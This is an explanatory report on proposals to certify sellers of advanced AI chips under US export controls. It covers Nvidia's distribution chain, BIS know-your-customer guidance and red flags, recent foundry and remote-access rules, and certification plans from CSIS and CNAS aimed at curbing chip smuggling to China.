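# Know Your Customer Certification for Sellers of AI Chips

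## How AI chips reach their buyers and what customer checks are

Know Your Customer certification is a proposal for a US government agency, most likely the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), to approve the companies that sell advanced AI chips. To get approval, a company would have to verify who its customers are and where the chips will go.

BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods. An advanced AI chip here means a processor for AI work powerful enough to fall under those controls, whether sold alone or built into a server. Nvidia designs more of these chips than any other company, and AMD is its closest American rival. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China for national security reasons.

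Some chips reach China despite the restrictions. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony for the hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he conceded that no company can stop smuggling alone. In May 2025, however, he had said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026). The research group Epoch AI finds signs that smuggling, which analysts thought was small in late 2023, has since grown.

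### Export controls, licences and diversion

An export control is a legal limit on sending a product, software or technical knowledge abroad. Where one applies, the seller often needs a government licence to export. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide for companies in the trade by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the factors that generally decide whether a licence is needed: the classification of the item, the country of destination, the end user and the end use. The end user is the party that finally operates the chips, as distinct from those that buy, ship or invoice them. BIS also regulates re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single foreign country, so a reseller in Malaysia can break US law by selling a controlled server to a buyer in Shanghai.

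AI chips are classified by their technical specifications. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the main measures as a chip's total processing performance, its "performance density" (roughly, performance for a given area of silicon), and the rates at which it exchanges data with memory and with other chips. Controls announced in 2022 covered China and Russia. In October 2023 the government extended them to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also applied them to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore then needed a licence for the strongest chips, even for a data centre in Singapore. In November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which added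 licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The rule exempts companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the seller reports the transactions.

A licence can carry heavy conditions. In February 2026 the US government allowed Nvidia to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific customers in China if the chips were first inspected in the United States. Chips imported for this inspection are subject to a 25% tariff. Nvidia had earned nothing under the licence when it published its report.

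Another kind of control applies to named parties. The Entity List, often called the US trade blacklist, is a public register of foreign companies and other parties that sellers may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. According to Epoch AI, the early controls targeted named companies like Huawei or chipmaking equipment, and the Commerce Department did not restrict all advanced chips with certain characteristics until October 2022.

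Diversion is the movement of a controlled product to a person, place or use that the authorities have not approved. It can begin with a lawful sale. For example, a server maker can sell a server to a genuine company in a permitted country, and that company can resell it to another company that ships it to China. The server maker may have broken no rule and may never learn of the diversion.

### From the designer to the end user

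Nvidia relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung produce the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the finished products. These companies know what they are building and who ordered it, but they have little reason to know who will use it.

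Nvidia then sells to what it calls direct customers. Some are server makers, which build the chips into machines that they sell under their own brand or make to another company's design. Others are distributors, which buy in bulk and supply smaller dealers, or system integrators, which combine servers, networking and software into a working installation. A few cloud companies and AI developers also buy directly. Everyone who gets Nvidia products through one of these buyers is an indirect customer, and Nvidia says many of them buy through several intermediaries. Sales are concentrated among the largest direct customers. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's $215.9 billion in revenue and another for 14%, according to the company's *Segment Information* (2026).

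Suppose a server maker buys eight chips from Nvidia and builds them into one machine. It sells the machine to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller, which sells it to a cloud company that installs it and rents out its computing power. Nvidia has a contract with the server maker and knows where it shipped the chips. The server maker knows the distributor and may have a form naming the intended end user, but it relies on others for that name to be accurate. The distributor knows the reseller, but only the reseller deals with the cloud company, and only the cloud company knows who is renting. Each company has good information about its direct customer and, at best, second-hand information about anyone further down the chain.

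In practice Nvidia sees somewhat more than this. Its engineers help cloud companies and large businesses design and tune their installations. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US regulators, mentions warranties of one to three years for end users. The company can also estimate that some indirect customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue, which it could hardly do without knowing who they are. Nvidia can learn a good deal about a big customer from this kind of contact, but it is much weaker evidence that every server stays where the customer first installed it.

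For certification, a chip designer or server maker that sells first-hand is a primary seller, and a distributor or reseller that buys from one and sells on is a third-party seller. In the example, Nvidia and the server maker are both primary sellers, but only the reseller chooses the cloud company. The reseller may be a small business with no compliance staff.

### Where the invoice goes and where the chip goes

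An invoice reveals little about a chip's location. In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion of sales, 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore. It shipped less than 2% of revenue (under about $2.6 billion) there, so at least $21 billion of the goods invoiced in Singapore went elsewhere. Nvidia says customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, an ordinary practice for multinational companies.

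Nvidia has since stopped reporting revenue by billing address. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, it began sorting revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years to match, so sales for those years can now be broken down by either method.

| Nvidia revenue, fiscal 2025 ($ billion) | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
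| Singapore | 23.7 | (within "Other") |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

Most of the money that moves between the columns goes to the United States, which fits Nvidia's account of American companies paying through foreign offices. But China's total also rises, by $7.9 billion. Companies headquartered in China were evidently buying on a large scale through addresses outside the country, so anyone who looked only at billing addresses would have missed a good part of Chinese demand. These purchases do not prove diversion, because many Nvidia products fell below the control thresholds, and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China, needed no licence until April 2025.

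Neither column shows where the chips are. Nvidia cautions that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters location, and it estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia could not have reported the 2% figure without records of where it shipped its goods, so Caro goes a little too far in taking the Singapore figures as a sign that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up. But those records don't cover what happens after the first delivery, which is when the kind of diversion described above takes place.

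### The five steps of a customer check

Know Your Customer (KYC) is the duty of a seller or bank to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for, and to keep checking afterwards. The term comes from banking. In the chip trade, KYC has five steps.

The seller starts by identifying the customer. It collects the company's registered name, number and address, finds out who is placing the order and on whose authority, and confirms these details from sources the customer does not control. It also compares the buyer with the other parties to the transaction. If one company orders, a second pays and a third takes delivery, the seller needs to know how they are connected.

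Then it looks for the beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls the company, directly or through other companies. This step exists because shell companies, which have little or no business of their own, often serve to hide who is buying. Chip sellers must also trace the chain of companies upwards because US licence rules depend on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Under its November 2026 rule, BIS expects chip exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or in the arms-embargoed countries.

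Establishing the end use means finding out what the customer will do with the chips and where. Morrison Foerster recommends checking independently that a buyer has the power, cooling and floor space for the equipment it has ordered. For example, 500 servers that each draw ten kilowatts need five megawatts before cooling, so a buyer whose only premises are a rented office cannot be planning to run them there. A legitimate reseller may have no suitable site, in which case the same check applies to the reseller's customer.

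The seller uses these facts to judge the risk. An established cloud company filling its own data centre in Germany needs less checking than a firm founded last month that wants delivery to a freight warehouse. Sellers look for red flags, which are listed warning signs that oblige them to ask more questions before going ahead. Examples in the guidance are shipment through a common transit hub, opaque ownership, payment from a company with no visible part in the deal, and requests to relabel or repackage the goods. Few of these are strong evidence of wrongdoing on their own. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises that no single measure is enough in every case, and that leaving one out does not by itself make a compliance plan inadequate. This advice is sensible for a company's lawyers but less helpful to an agency that has to decide whether a seller passes or fails.

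Finally, the seller keeps monitoring customers after the sale, because they may change owners, move equipment or go out of business, and a server can change hands long after a legitimate first sale. A seller's contracts can include audit rights and require customers to cooperate with end-use checks, in which officials visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Sellers can also use technical tools. Nvidia, for example, has built a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Monitoring is the hardest step for a hardware seller, because it has little leverage over a customer that has already paid and taken delivery.

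Nvidia already does much of this. In his testimony, Huang described a global team that evaluates potential sales, does due diligence and identifies red flags, and two new senior posts to help lead it. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That statement depends on what Nvidia believed about its customers, and a seller that asks few questions will have few grounds for suspicion. Certification would replace the seller's own standard of inquiry with one set by an agency.

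### Screening, licensing and checks by cloud companies

Sellers and officials often mention KYC together with sanctions-list screening, which is a much smaller task. Screening software compares the names in a transaction with government lists such as the Entity List. It is quick and cheap, and it catches listed companies that buy under their own names. A shell company registered last month won't be on any list, so it will pass screening, but a seller that asked about its owners, premises and source of money might reject it.

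Under licensing, officials rather than the seller decide whether a sale can go ahead. They decide before the goods move, largely on the basis of what the applicant tells them. The applicant learns those facts through KYC, and a licence based on a false account of the end user offers no protection. KYC also matters when no licence is needed. Until November 2026, a sale of advanced chips to a Malaysian company with no parent in an embargoed country generally needed no licence, so the seller's own checks were the main safeguard at the point of sale. A licence can also require KYC. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for certain older chips to China case by case, under conditions that include customer screening and KYC procedures by the companies involved.

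Cloud companies do a different kind of KYC, on customers who rent computing power rather than buy chips. A developer in Beijing can train a model over the internet on servers in Malaysia. Because no hardware moves, this is diversion only if a licence condition or other rule forbids that use. A cloud company can monitor its customers more easily than a chip seller can. It can log who uses its machines, when and from where, and it can close an account the same day. But its customers are more numerous, come and go quickly, and can disguise their location.

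US law has only recently begun to cover this business. The licensing policy of January 2026 restricts remote access to the licensed chips for users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and for users whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. In the same month, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access expressly within export-control law. The November rule restricts remote access indirectly, through the sale of the hardware. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those that online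 shops use to suggest products. A company that sells chips to an overseas data centre must therefore ask about the data centre's tenants as well as its owners.

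## What US law already asks of chip sellers

Chip sellers' duties under US law come from the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law does not require sellers to check every customer, and many of their duties depend on what they know. Some licence requirements apply whatever the seller believes about the buyer, such as the requirement for shipping a controlled chip to Shanghai. Other rules restrict a sale only if the seller knows of a forbidden end use, end user or destination. A general prohibition also stops anyone from going ahead with a deal while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

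### What counts as knowledge

The regulations define knowledge broadly. It includes knowing that something is true or substantially certain to happen, and also "awareness of a high probability" that it is true or will happen, according to the passage the law firm MassPoint quotes. Officials can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them, which lawyers call wilful blindness.

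Suppose a buyer in Kuala Lumpur has no data centre, wants the crates left sealed and has asked a salesperson about onward freight to Shenzhen. The seller would struggle to deny knowing that the servers are going to China, even though nobody has told it so. Similarly, the law firm Davis Polk writes that BIS can treat a bank as knowing of a violation if the bank finances a deal despite red flags.

BIS's 1996 *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, which contains its "Know Your Customer" guidance, explains how exporters should act under this standard. The seller looks for anything abnormal in the transaction. If it finds a red flag, it must investigate and ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. It then reconsiders everything it has learned. If there is a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. If doubts remain, the seller should either drop the deal or give BIS the relevant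 information, for instance in a licence application, and wait. If the seller proceeds anyway, BIS may treat it as having known.

BIS tells exporters that if they see no red flags, they have "no affirmative duty" to ask further questions or verify what the customer has told them, unless another rule expressly requires it. This is much less than the five-step check described earlier, since the seller does not have to trace the beneficial owner or confirm the delivery address. A competent smuggler will try to avoid raising red flags.

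Under the guidance, a company must not "self-blind", which means cutting off information that would arrive in the normal course of business. For example, it must not have its sales staff discourage customers from discussing where the goods will go. A policy of avoiding bad news gives no protection and usually counts against the company in an enforcement case. BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm, so a salesperson's doubts need to reach a senior person who can act on them. But a small reseller that takes orders by email and ships from a warehouse receives little information in the normal course of business, so it has little to cut off.

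The supplement lists 29 red flags. The older ones are general, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer offering cash for a very expensive machine, or paperwork that gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. Some of the others concern semiconductors. One that matters a great deal for AI chips is uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user, particularly for products such as advanced computing items, where the seller would typically have this information. BIS gives the example of a distributor with no factory ordering chipmaking equipment that the supplier normally customises or installs for the end user. A seller in that position has a duty to ask because it does not know who the end user is.

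The guidance states that it "does not change or interpret" the regulations. BIS (2004) proposed a rule that would have deleted that statement and made the red flags part of a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for exporters that follow set steps. The statement is still there. Even a seller that follows the guidance carefully cannot be certain that BIS will agree it has done enough.

### The chip guidance of May 2025

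On 13 May 2025, BIS applied this approach to AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which adds 11 red flags in response to diversion schemes the agency had identified.

Two of BIS's red flags concern the customer's history. The first applies if the customer never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. The second applies if it received them before then but received significantly more afterwards. BIS presumably wanted sellers to notice companies that were founded or expanded to serve Chinese demand. Read literally, though, the two flags cover almost everyone who now buys AI chips in bulk. A cloud company founded in 2023 fits the first, and an older one that has expanded for the AI boom fits the second. The flags therefore do little to help a seller distinguish a smuggler from an honest buyer,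 but they make it hard for the seller to argue that a large order raised no red flags.

Several other warning signs concern addresses and online presence. Sellers should be suspicious of a customer that gives only a residential address for more chips than one person could use, has little or no presence online, or has an English website that differs in worrying ways from the version in another language. They should also be suspicious if the reported end user's address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company, or if the chips are going to a business such as a bank or mail centre that has no use for so many. Another warning sign is an address the same as, or similar to, that of a party on a US restricted list. A seller can check most of these remotely in an afternoon.

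The remaining red flags require more of the customer's cooperation:

- The seller does not know where the chips will finally be delivered or installed, or cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The purchaser's address is in a country for which the chips need a licence.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run the equipment.
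- A cloud company cannot confirm that none of its users have their headquarters in China.

BIS also lists seven actions that companies should take with new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. Sellers should check when the customer was founded, who owns it, and whether its business fits the order. They should tell the customer in advance about the licence requirements and obtain a certificate that identifies the end user, the end use and the other parties to the deal. They should also get a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. They should give extra scrutiny to data centres that can run more than ten megawatts of these servers. At ten kilowatts per server, ten megawatts would power about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling.

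Much of this evidence consists of the customer's own statements. BIS describes visits to the data centre, or confirmation by independent auditors, only as a best practice. Its suggested customer questionnaire also lets buyers answer that they will hold the chips in stock. This option is reasonable because a distributor often has no end user to name when it buys, but it leaves the seller without the most important fact, which is who will use the chips. BIS partly makes up for this by suggesting that customers promise to pass the export rules on to their own customers.

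The guidance consists mostly of recommendations, and BIS does not want them to replace checks that a company already finds effective. Their legal force is indirect. For instance, a customer's refusal to sign one of the suggested statements may be a red flag, and if it is, the older duty to investigate applies. A seller that ignored the list would also struggle to explain later why it had seen nothing suspicious.

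### Foundries and their customers

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design, so it has to worry that a designer is ordering on behalf of a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule for foundries and the companies that package and test chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents the rule as a response to public requests for clearer procedures. Companies had to comply from 31 January, just over two weeks after the rule took effect, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

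Under the foundry rule, a foundry must presume that the advanced logic chips the rule covers are controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. This is easier to show if the designer has "approved" or "authorised" status. Authorised designers supply information about themselves on a standard vetting form. The general guidance lets a seller trust its customer until something looks wrong, whereas under the foundry rule the presumption must be overcome before the foundry can ship an unfamiliar designer's chips without a licence.

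Foundries also have better evidence than most sellers, because they make the product themselves. One red flag in BIS's supplement covers chips that will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, if they are made for a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The foundry can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the transistor density of its process by the chip's area. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, for example, a 400-square-millimetre chip has at most about 40 billion, which is below the limit. If the estimate is above the limit, the foundry can count more precisely from the design file. Neither method depends on what the customer says, whereas a reseller has no comparable way to check what a buyer will do with a server.

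Some in Congress doubt that the government is enforcing these duties. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member wants the government to enforce a Biden-era export control so that chipmakers "conduct adequate due diligence on their customers", a description that fits the foundry rule. BIS tightened that rule in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

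### Who owns the buyer

The Entity List used to cover only the companies named on it. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and sellers could supply it unless another rule prohibited the sale. In September 2025, BIS announced a rule to close this gap. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the rule restricts any company at least 50% owned by one or more companies on the Entity List or on a similar list of military end users. For example, a Singapore firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would face the same restrictions, even though neither owner has a majority.

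A significant minority stake held by a listed party would be a red flag. An exporter that knew a foreign party had a listed owner would also have to work out what percentage that owner held. If it could not, it would have to obtain any licence that the owner's listing required. This is close to the beneficial-ownership step of a full customer check, but it would begin only once the exporter knew about the owner.

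The rule is not in force. BIS suspended it about six weeks after publishing it, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

The suspension leaves a smaller gap for AI chips than for other goods, because a separate rule requires licences based on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Exporters had some reason to be unsure about that rule after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to license AI chips worldwide. But in guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences under the headquarters rule, which has been in force since November 2023,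 as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes.

These rules are weaker inside the United States. Haslam (2026) reported in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* that Nvidia sells advanced chips to two Californian companies with Chinese parents. One is among Nvidia's "preferred partners", and the other changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent. A sale from one Californian company to another is not an export, so the headquarters rule does not by itself require a licence. The suspended affiliates rule extends the same kind of export restriction, so reinstating it would not stop a purely domestic sale either.

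A seller would want to know about Chinese ownership before handing over hardware that a customer could later export, although that ownership does not show that either company has diverted anything. Several of the May 2025 red flags expressly cover domestic customers. A seller that screened only the renamed firm's new name could easily miss the connection. The supplement has a red flag for a similar situation, in which a new customer shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List.

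### Screening by Chinese buyers of the H200

In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where it had generally refused them before, and gave some Chinese buyers a role in the checking. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

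The applicant, usually the seller, must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons purposes. It must show that, for any given product, the computing power it sends to China will be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers. It must also obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's KYC procedures for keeping forbidden users off the chips, and send this to BIS with a description of the buyer's physical security. If the buyer will rent out computing power, the applicant must list any intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

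The rule requires independent testing of the chips but not independent inspection of the customer. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm their specifications before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory cannot have a financial interest in any party to the deal, and BIS can withdraw its qualification at any time for any reason. BIS gets most of its information about the buyer from the buyer, through a seller that wants the deal to go through.

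The weakness of a paper check is that a firm with an empty office in Beijing could submit a well-written screening policy, a floor plan with guards and cameras, and a list of respectable tenants. Its file might look better than that of a genuine data centre with a careless compliance department. Somebody would have to visit, or look for independent evidence of the site's power supply, to find out which was real. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of what applicants certify, by any methods it considers appropriate. Officials can visit, but the policy does not commit them to doing so before they approve a sale.

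The agency's paperwork estimate suggests that it did not expect long investigations. It predicted about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work in total, or 17 minutes for each application. That is barely enough time to read a customer's screening policy, and not enough to test it. However, agencies make these estimates to comply with a law on paperwork, and they are a poor guide to how much time a careful company would spend.

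The buyer's incentives are also a problem, because it has to turn away paying customers, some of them perhaps Chinese military suppliers, to satisfy a foreign government. It might do this to protect its future supply of chips, but only if it thinks BIS is likely to notice a breach.

### Remote access after November 2026

Until recently, a data centre could rent controlled chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network fell outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The chips had to reach the data centre lawfully, but the regulations did not generally cover what its tenants did with them. But in May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company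 could require a licence if the seller knew that the company would train AI models for Chinese parties, for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes much further. It requires a licence if the exporter knows, at the time of sale, that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 570 chips would reach this limit if each had 21,000 units, the ceiling for the January licensing policy, and it would take more chips if they were weaker. Chips at several sites count together if the operator runs the sites as one linked system.

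The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre first serves German companies and later rents a large share of its capacity to a Chinese one, the operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about whether these earlier arrangements were legal open to dispute, which is understandable given the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

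The most important words for chip sellers may be in the rule's summary, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes that to comply with the new control, chip exporters, like data centres and foundries abroad, must carry out "robust due diligence" on the companies they supply. This is stronger than anything in the general guidance. Yet the licence requirement for data centres still depends on knowledge, so an exporter with no reason to suspect a data centre's tenants does not need a licence under it. The two statements are consistent if BIS intends to treat a seller that did no serious checking as having avoided the facts. The general guidance already allows for express duties to inquire, and the November rule amends the same part of the regulations. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 and have good reason to ask how much checking is enough.

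### Whether Nvidia had to know its end users

*Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* (Geraghty, 2026) argues that US law requires companies to ask questions, verify what they hear and stay out of suspicious deals. Geraghty was responding to an argument about Nvidia's legal duties that Huang's testimony had set off the day before, on 3 December 2026. Huang's supporters had insisted that nobody at Nvidia could have known that customers were reselling chips to hostile buyers in China, and Geraghty replied that "the law says the exact opposite".

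The two sides disagree partly because Huang's supporters are talking about what Nvidia was able to find out, while Geraghty is talking about what it had to ask. A company can ask every question the law requires and still be deceived. If it had no reason to doubt the answers, it probably lacked knowledge in the legal sense, and the later diversion would not make its original sale a violation of the rules that depend on knowledge.

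Geraghty's account is accurate only for sales with red flags. When there were none, BIS's guidance expressly let exporters rely on what customers told them. Since May 2025, the red flags have included an unknown installation address, an unknown parent company and a sharp rise in purchases since 2022. Few large orders for AI chips could have avoided all of these, so when Nvidia was the exporter, it would usually have had a duty to make inquiries.

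It is less clear how far down the chain Nvidia had to inquire. Some intermediaries order from Nvidia before they have an end user, and the guidance accepts purchases for stock. It would be hard to argue that Nvidia broke the law simply because it could not name the final operator of every chip in a distributor's warehouse. The argument would be stronger if Nvidia's staff had learned that a distributor's customers had no data centres and had kept supplying that distributor without asking why.

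Huang's assurance that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them does not establish that Nvidia complied with the law. Legally, knowledge also includes awareness of a high probability of diversion and deliberate avoidance of the facts. An investigator would want to see what information Nvidia's sales and engineering staff received, when they received it and what they did next. The law required Nvidia to follow up warning signs and not to avoid information about its buyers. This is a substantial duty, but it did not require Nvidia to know every end user.

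### What the rules leave out

A company does not need BIS's approval as a seller to deal in AI chips. A licence authorises particular exports, and a reseller that sells only where no licence is needed may never have to apply for one. BIS does approve other participants in the trade. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a scheme BIS opened in 2024 to approve data centres in advance, so that exporters could ship to them without separate licences. In July 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it was approving the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a licence. The foundry rule gives special status to chip designers, and the H200 policy sets qualifications for testing laboratories. The certification proposals would extend this kind of approval to sellers, who choose the customers.

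The rules described here do not subject sellers to routine audits of their customer checks either. BIS can investigate a company and impose audits after finding a violation. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping chipmaking machines to a Chinese company on the Entity List without a licence. BIS described this as the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. The settlement also requires the company to audit its export compliance several times and to certify to BIS each year in connection with the audits. The threat of such a penalty gives a large manufacturer a strong reason to be careful, but it has less effect on a small reseller with few assets, which can close before an investigation ends.

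Sellers also have no general duty to report suspicious orders. Some reporting duties exist, such as the one in the November rule for sales to American-owned companies in Malaysia and four other countries, but they cover ordinary transactions. An exporter that still has doubts after its inquiries can submit the facts to BIS or refuse the order. Even a company that discovers its own violation often reports it voluntarily. The German manufacturer Bosch made what BIS calls a voluntary self-disclosure covering $72 million of shipments to Huawei and its affiliates, and agreed in June 2026 to a penalty of half that amount.

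Banks file suspicious activity reports with the US Treasury. Abdelhady's *BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions* notes that in November 2023 the Treasury and BIS announced a special term for marking reports about export-control evasion. A bank suspicious of a payment for servers can therefore alert the authorities through an established channel. The reseller that received the order may know much more about the buyer, but it can turn the buyer away without telling anyone. The buyer can then place the same order with another reseller, which will not know about the refusal.

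## The proposal to certify chip sellers

Harithas (2024) set out a detailed plan for certifying chip sellers in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also in Washington, published a looser version that relies on voluntary checks. Both plans leave an agency much to decide, such as how large an order must be before the full checks apply.

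### Approved sellers, waybills and shippers

Harithas divides chip smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, getting them past customs, shipping them out of port and moving them through other countries to hide their destination. The report lists 11 tactics, including shell companies, false cargo labels and couriers who carry chips on their bodies. Harithas thinks detection gets harder at each stage and becomes impractical once the chips have passed through several countries. This is why Harithas wants the government to concentrate on the sale, and to spend less effort on blacklists and more on deciding "who gets to play". *CyberScoop*'s opinion article *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* draws a similar conclusion from a series of federal indictments.

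To join Harithas's approved list, distributors, resellers, server makers and logistics firms would have to complete a workshop. BIS experts and customs officials from partner countries would teach them the export rules, current smuggling tactics, and how to recognise shell companies and fill in new shipping documents. Participants would then take a test, perhaps with multiple-choice questions and practice cases. BIS would hold refresher workshops at least once a year. A seller could lose its certificate if an audit or spot check found that it had neglected its customer checks.

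Certification would mainly address ignorance. Harithas expects it to help small resellers that break the rules by accident because they lack trained staff and cannot afford the databases that large distributors use. It would do less to stop buyers who lie well. Harithas thinks shell companies have a high chance of passing even strict human checks, since a practised one does some real business and can produce convincing accounts. A test score also shows only that someone at the company knew the right answers when they took the test. The list would also leave out Nvidia. Harithas wrote that major chipmakers do not sell directly to businesses, but Nvidia sells directly to some cloud companies and AI developers.

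The plan also covers transport. Each shipment would have a digital waybill with a scannable code and the quantity, value, origin and destination of the chips. Customs officers would sign it at every checkpoint. The buyer would have to name a preapproved logistics firm when ordering, or the seller would cancel the sale. BIS would judge logistics firms on their five-year record, background checks on staff, finances and use of direct routes. Each month, every firm would report to BIS any shipment that had not arrived within a set period of two to four weeks.

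These reports would reveal cargo that disappears in transit, but not a front company that accepts delivery at its own warehouse, signs the waybill and ships the servers to China a month later, because every document would be in order. Harithas also suggests paying distributors and resellers a small share of the fee for each waybill, which would encourage them to use the system but also reward them for shipping more. The incentive for logistics firms is better designed, since they would get faster customs treatment only if they accepted BIS audits.

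### Voluntary checks that BIS would verify

Harithas blames much of the problem on a lack of skill and money. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Timothy Fist, puts more weight on incentives. They argue that current law gives chip companies a reason to know as little as possible about who ends up with their products. They roughly estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

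Some chip companies already do more than the law requires by verifying addresses, auditing distributors' sales data and forbidding customers to resell chips. EMSNow's *The Critical Effort to Combat Illicit Chip Diversion*, which gives the industry's side, adds that companies have strengthened the end-use certificates they ask customers for. Grunewald and Fist doubt that such steps will cut smuggling dramatically, because most of it probably happens after distributors have sold the chips.

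Under the proposal, Nvidia and other exporters would apply stronger checks to all substantial purchases. Each company would write a detailed plan and share it confidentially with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), other officials and congressional committees. BIS would periodically verify that the company was following its plan and, if necessary, examine its files on past customers. Nvidia could get its partners to make the same checks by refusing to supply those that would not. It has an estimated 80 to 95% of the AI chip market, so a server maker that refused would struggle to find another supplier.

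This approach is attractive because it would be fast. CNAS thinks BIS could probably do its part without extra funding, and Congress would not need to act. But BIS would have no certification to withdraw, so if it found that a reseller was not actually carrying out its checks, it could complain to Nvidia or look for a violation of existing law, but it could not suspend the reseller. Companies that compete for the same customers also have a reason to write undemanding plans.

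Grunewald and Fist would make one duty compulsory. An owner that sold or moved more than 100 controlled items within three months would have to notify BIS by the end of the month after the transfer, if a foreign company or location was involved. The notice would list each item's serial number, its new owner and the operator of the site where it was going. Under their draft text for the regulations, carrying a server from one building to another counts as moving it, even if both buildings belong to the same company.

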